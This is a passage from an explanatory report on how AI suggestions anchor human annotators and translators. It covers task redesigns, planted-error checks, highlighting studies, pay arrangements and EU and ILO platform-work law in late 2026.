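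In the evidence role, annotators help developers find something out, which may be a fact such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. Anchoring then leaves the developers with fewer independent opinions than they paid for, and agreement between annotators may give them false confidence. The developers can still consult a pharmacist or another reliable source.

Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat a swear word from a popular song. Disagreement is part of the answer to such questions, so Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side, not just the majority's verdict. Anchoring distorts that percentage, and no expert can say what it should have been, so developers would have to ask people who hadn't seen the suggestion. If a developer had wanted to know how ordinary people interpret the New York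 vaccination conversations, labels from people who had seen GPT-4's list would have partly reflected GPT-4's suggestions instead.

In the authority role, annotators decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Suppose 45% of a representative panel would choose "decline" unaided, but 60% choose it after seeing an AI's recommendation. Even if declining is sensible, the recommendation has changed the outcome of something like a vote. The developers can't fix this by substituting the result they think the panel would have reached, because the developers would then be making the decision instead of the panel.

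Translators mostly do the first two kinds of work, following a client's style guide and establishing what a source text means. They don't usually decide things on behalf of the public, so their experience is a reasonable guide to fact-checking but a poor guide to representative panels.

Grading criteria make anchoring harder to correct, even in the extension role. Coyne regards developers as extending their own judgment when they write principles for an AI system to apply. Developers can normally overrule an annotator who has relied too heavily on a machine, but if they started from an AI's draft of the principles, they may have overlooked the same things.

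## Changes to tasks and contracts, and the evidence for each

Developers can't easily remove a machine's influence from labels afterwards, so it makes sense to change the task before annotators start. Developers can change what annotators see and are asked, and companies and governments can change the terms on which they work. Researchers have tested only some of these changes, and a few that improve the labels make the job worse.

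### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to ask the annotator for her own verdict first. She compares two answers to the pasta question and records that the shorter one is better. She then sees that a second model rated the longer one higher. She may change her mind, but the developer keeps both verdicts and can compare them to see how much the suggestion influenced her.

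The first verdicts also restore the benefit of asking several people, most of which disappears when they copy the same machine.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before relying on a simulated AI's advice about changing ingredients in meals. One was to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most.

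Changing the reading order alone may not be enough. In Volkart and colleagues' study, students corrected as many errors when they saw the machine draft first as when they saw the source first. However, they didn't have to write anything down before seeing the draft.

The time this change adds depends on how much time the suggestions were saving. AI marks saved Zouhar and colleagues' raters only a few seconds per segment, so they would lose little. Choi and colleagues' policy specialists worked more than twice as fast with GPT-4's labels, and would lose most of that gain.

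A cheaper option is to leave the suggestions off a random tenth of the items. At the specialists' speeds, this would lengthen the job by about 13%. The developer can then compare how often people agree with the machine when they see its labels and when they don't. With 200 items left without suggestions, the agreement rate for those items is accurate to within about seven percentage points. That is enough to detect a jump of more than 40 points, like the one in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but it could miss a shift of five. The comparison measures how much the suggestions influence people, so the developer still needs experts to check a sample to find out whether that influence did any harm.

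For people who edit answers, the tenth done without suggestions could be answers they write themselves. The developer could then see which of the model's phrases appear only in edited answers, and the annotators would get a break from correcting. The Swiss linguists found translation much more stimulating than post-editing, which suggests that mixed work would be less boring, but they rated each task separately, not a mixture. Some annotators would rather keep the machine's help, since most of those whose company gave them software for outlining objects preferred it to drawing by hand.

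### Planting errors

A developer can also plant known errors to check whether people are still reading carefully. Some of the errors should be hard to find without checking the source, like a missing "not" in the medicine leaflet, because people can catch nonsense without looking at the source. The developer has to remove every planted error afterwards, or a patient could be given a leaflet that contains one.

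Planted errors can show how well a group of people is working, but a handful of them is too few to judge one person reliably. Suppose a company plants ten errors in each annotator's work and withholds pay from anyone who finds fewer than seven. An annotator who finds 80% of errors in the long run would lose her pay about 12% of the time by chance. One who finds only 60% would be paid 38% of the time.

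The penalty would also give annotators good reason to mark anything doubtful, since missing an error could cost them a day's pay. The company would get fewer missed errors but more false alarms, and annotators would work all day knowing that some of the material was there to trick them.

The same errors could instead be used for teaching. At the end of the day, the annotator could see which ones she had missed, with no effect on her pay, and learn from them. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study, who often didn't know the rules for reporting emissions, never found out which figures they had got wrong.

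### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software that marks likely errors could direct a post-editor's attention to the sentences that need it. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this. It studied 42 professional translators working from English into Italian and Dutch on medical abstracts and social media posts, which had been translated by a neural system with freely available weights.

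In the main experiment, 12 translators in each language post-edited the same texts. The researchers first timed them on a similar task, then divided them into four groups, each with one fast, one average and one slow translator. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier post-editors had changed, which served as the best case. The third saw highlights on errors predicted by a program trained on human error marks. The fourth saw highlights where the translation system was uncertain, which the researchers measured by running it ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off.

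The table shows how much of the text the translators changed.

| Source of the highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5% | 14% |
| Earlier human edits | 12% | 10% |
| Trained error-finding program | 16% | 9% |
| Translation system's uncertainty | 13% | 11% |

Italian translators who saw highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part. But each figure comes from three people, and much of the same pattern would appear if the three Italians working without highlights happened to edit unusually lightly.

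To test whether the highlights steered translators, the researchers compared the highlights with edits by translators who hadn't seen them. In Dutch, passages highlighted on the basis of human edits were 4.3 times as likely to be changed as other text when translators saw the highlights, and 2.6 times as likely when they didn't, so the highlights had drawn edits towards the marked passages. In Italian, the ratio was 4.6 among translators who saw the highlights and 6.0 among those who didn't. The highlights there mostly marked text that translators would have changed anyway, and the extra edits were spread more widely.

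No kind of highlight made people consistently faster. The translators who had been fast beforehand stayed fast, whatever they saw. Two-thirds of those with highlights worked more slowly on the medical texts than they later did without them, sometimes taking twice as long. The same share worked up to three times faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues think that a highlight in a medical text may prompt the translator to check a term, while many problems in social media posts are stylistic and quick to fix. If so, some of the extra time on the medical texts went into useful checking.

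The paper's main text reports that highlights made the Italian translators faster, but the coefficients in its statistical model of editing time indicate longer times.

Other translators then scored 148 of the segments and found little difference in overall quality. The highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted. In one, the Dutch draft dropped the negation from "No significant differences were found". Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without, which is at most two or three extra errors per person.

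However, most of the planted errors were highlighted, so this result shows that people attend to marked errors, but not whether they become less alert to unmarked ones. Zouhar and colleagues' earlier test is more reassuring on that point because their raters noticed unmarked damage, though the damage was easy to see.

Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors. Some called the highlights distracting, and only one of those given the human-made ones said they made the work faster and easier. The results suggest the highlights influenced the translators more than they realised, so asking annotators whether a tool sways them isn't a good test of whether it does. Their complaints about distraction still matter, since they have to look at the highlights all day.

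Highlighting in AI answers seems most useful on claims that a person can check. In the pasta answer, marking "higher temperature" could prompt an annotator to look up a claim she would otherwise have accepted, while marking a clumsy phrase would mostly add to her reading.

### Attitudes, labels and the wording of questions

If people who distrust machine translation do worse work with it, training that changes their attitude might help. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, studied whether attitude affects the work of 11 English-to-Spanish legal translators with less than five years' experience. The translators rated their attitudes to post-editing on seven-point scales, then post-edited 13 contracts over two weeks in 45-minute sessions, for €20 an hour. A reviewer scored the results for accuracy and fluency.

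The table gives the correlations as Kendall's tau.

| Translator's starting point | Accuracy | Fluency | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts post-editing | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Sees machine translation as a threat | −0.58 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| Likes post-editing | −0.31 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Has more post-editing experience | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.22 |

Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien conclude that translators with positive views worked faster and produced better translations. Their results for trust fit that conclusion, but translators who liked post-editing worked faster and produced less accurate and less fluent translations.

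The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the reported significance levels appear to treat all 143 translations as separate observations, although each translator gave her attitudes only once. With one observation per translator, or 11 in total, a correlation of 0.58 would still pass the usual significance test, but 0.36 would not.

Even the strongest link doesn't show that attitudes affect quality, because less skilled translators would produce worse translations and may also have more reason to feel threatened. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien recommend teaching translators about machine translation, but they didn't test whether this improves translators' work.

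Beck and colleagues found the opposite: sceptics were more accurate than people who viewed AI favourably. The quality of the machine's work could explain this. Most of the figures that counted in Beck's experiment were wrong, whereas the legal drafts scored 3.48 out of 4 for accuracy before anyone edited them. Trust helps when the machine is usually right. Training should therefore teach people where a particular system tends to fail, rather than simply to trust it more or less.

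Whether people are told that a machine wrote the draft probably matters less. The workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study followed GPT-4's labels closely whether or not a note said the labels came from AI. The academics who edited abstracts without knowing who had written them still changed the AI-written ones less. Hiding the source also has drawbacks, because a translator who doesn't know that a draft came from a machine can't watch for the errors machines tend to make or negotiate a suitable rate.

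Changing the question may be more promising. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short stretches of play in a simple driving game. Training them to compare the stretches in a particular way, or rewording the question, brought their choices closer to the pattern the learning method assumed.

If annotators comparing the pasta answers are asked "Which answer is better?", each must decide how to weigh accuracy against charm. Asking "Which answer contains fewer false statements?" gets them all to judge the same thing, but the developer must then ask about charm separately or go without ratings of it. If the annotators are meant to represent the public, training them to choose as the developer expects defeats that purpose.

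### Samples, refusals and steady work

Hourly pay gives translators no financial reason to skip checks, but agencies prefer per-word rates because they can quote them in advance. Agencies could still quote in advance if they set the rate after the translator has corrected a sample.

Suppose the translator corrects 100 words of the 1,000-word medicine leaflet, and both sides want her to earn €40 an hour. If the sample takes six minutes, the rate is €0.04 a word, and if it takes fifteen, the rate is €0.10. The agency now pays more when the draft is bad, though the translator can still earn more per hour by rushing the other 900 words. The rate would also be too high if she worked slowly on the sample, or too low if the sample were easier than the rest.

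Some drafts, like those that saved no time in the Czech experiment, aren't worth correcting at any discounted rate. A contract could let the translator discard such a draft and charge her full rate. This would cost the client little when the draft is bad, but the client would need a way to stop her from rejecting good ones, such as the same timed sample.

An annotator needs a similar option. If both pasta answers give the wrong boiling point, she should be able to reject the pair and still be paid for reading it. Otherwise she must either lose money or record a preference she doesn't have.

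Sakamoto and colleagues recommend steady work and more say for freelancers. Neither recommendation has been properly tested, and steady work requires an agency to promise jobs before it knows what its clients will order.

AI companies have made some comparable promises. In 2022, Google DeepMind and Partnership on AI published guidelines for DeepMind's data projects that call for pay above the local living wage, a pilot before the main job, tested instructions and regular communication with workers. A pilot helps annotators as a sample helps translators, because the company can time the task before it sets the pay. AFP reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also have rules on wellbeing or safety. But these are mostly promises by the client, and annotators often work for a contractor, so they may have no way to enforce them.

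### Platform work law in December 2026

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, on the Hungarian site 444, that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, published by Tech Policy Press the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) count eight countries that hadn't published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark.

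The delay matters because a directive doesn't normally give a worker rights against a private company until national law implements it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, but a fine doesn't help an annotator who has already lost her account.

Under the directive, a person who works through a platform counts as an employee if the platform controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can also ask for human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and Simet and Bacciarelli name translation among the services people now sell through platforms.

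The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a broader standard on 12 June 2026. Its Convention 193 covers platform workers online and in person, whether they are employees or self-employed. Amanda Brown, who negotiated for the workers' side, said it covers people who label AI training data, according to the news site People Matters.

The convention binds only states that ratify it (ILO, *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform*), and it needs two ratifications to enter into force. The law firm Littler considers US ratification unlikely (*ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*). Under ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), a ratifying state may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting both sides.

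Whether either law covers an annotator depends on where she works and for whom.

| Annotator | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer on a platform in Italy | Yes | If Italy ratifies |
| Freelancer on a platform in Germany | Once Germany passes a law | If Germany ratifies |
| Freelancer on a platform in Kenya | No | If Kenya ratifies |
| Employee of an outsourcing company in Ireland | Probably not | Probably not |

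The last row is uncertain. Both laws cover digital labour platforms, and an ordinary employer isn't one merely because its staff work on computers. But the convention also covers intermediaries that supply workers to a platform, which may include some outsourcing companies. Ordinary employment law protects the Irish employee in any case.

The convention would help with some of the problems that annotators report. De Stefano (2026) explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that platforms would have to tell people about automated monitoring before they start. Workers could get a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work, and a review if an automated decision suspends them or withholds money they are owed. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that a person must carry out the review,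 but the convention's text requires "appropriate human involvement", which a platform could read more narrowly.

These rules would apply to the company that withholds pay over planted errors. If software makes the decision, the annotator could ask for a review and point out that ten errors are too few to judge her by. The company might answer that, under its contract, it owes nothing for work that fails the test. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on national law and the courts.

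Neither law would set a self-employed annotator's pay. The convention requires that employees be paid at least the minimum wage, where there is one, but only calls on states to consider extending this to the self-employed. A freelancer who wants paid reading time, or an hourly rate without a cap, would still have to get it from the company.

The EU directive could also make it harder to improve labels. Haász notes that it bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressed or inattentive annotators may bias a reward model, which would be easier to test if a platform recorded how its annotators felt. But the platform could also use those records as a reason to give annotators less work. Researchers could avoid tracking mood by randomly varying working hours or breaks and comparing the labels.
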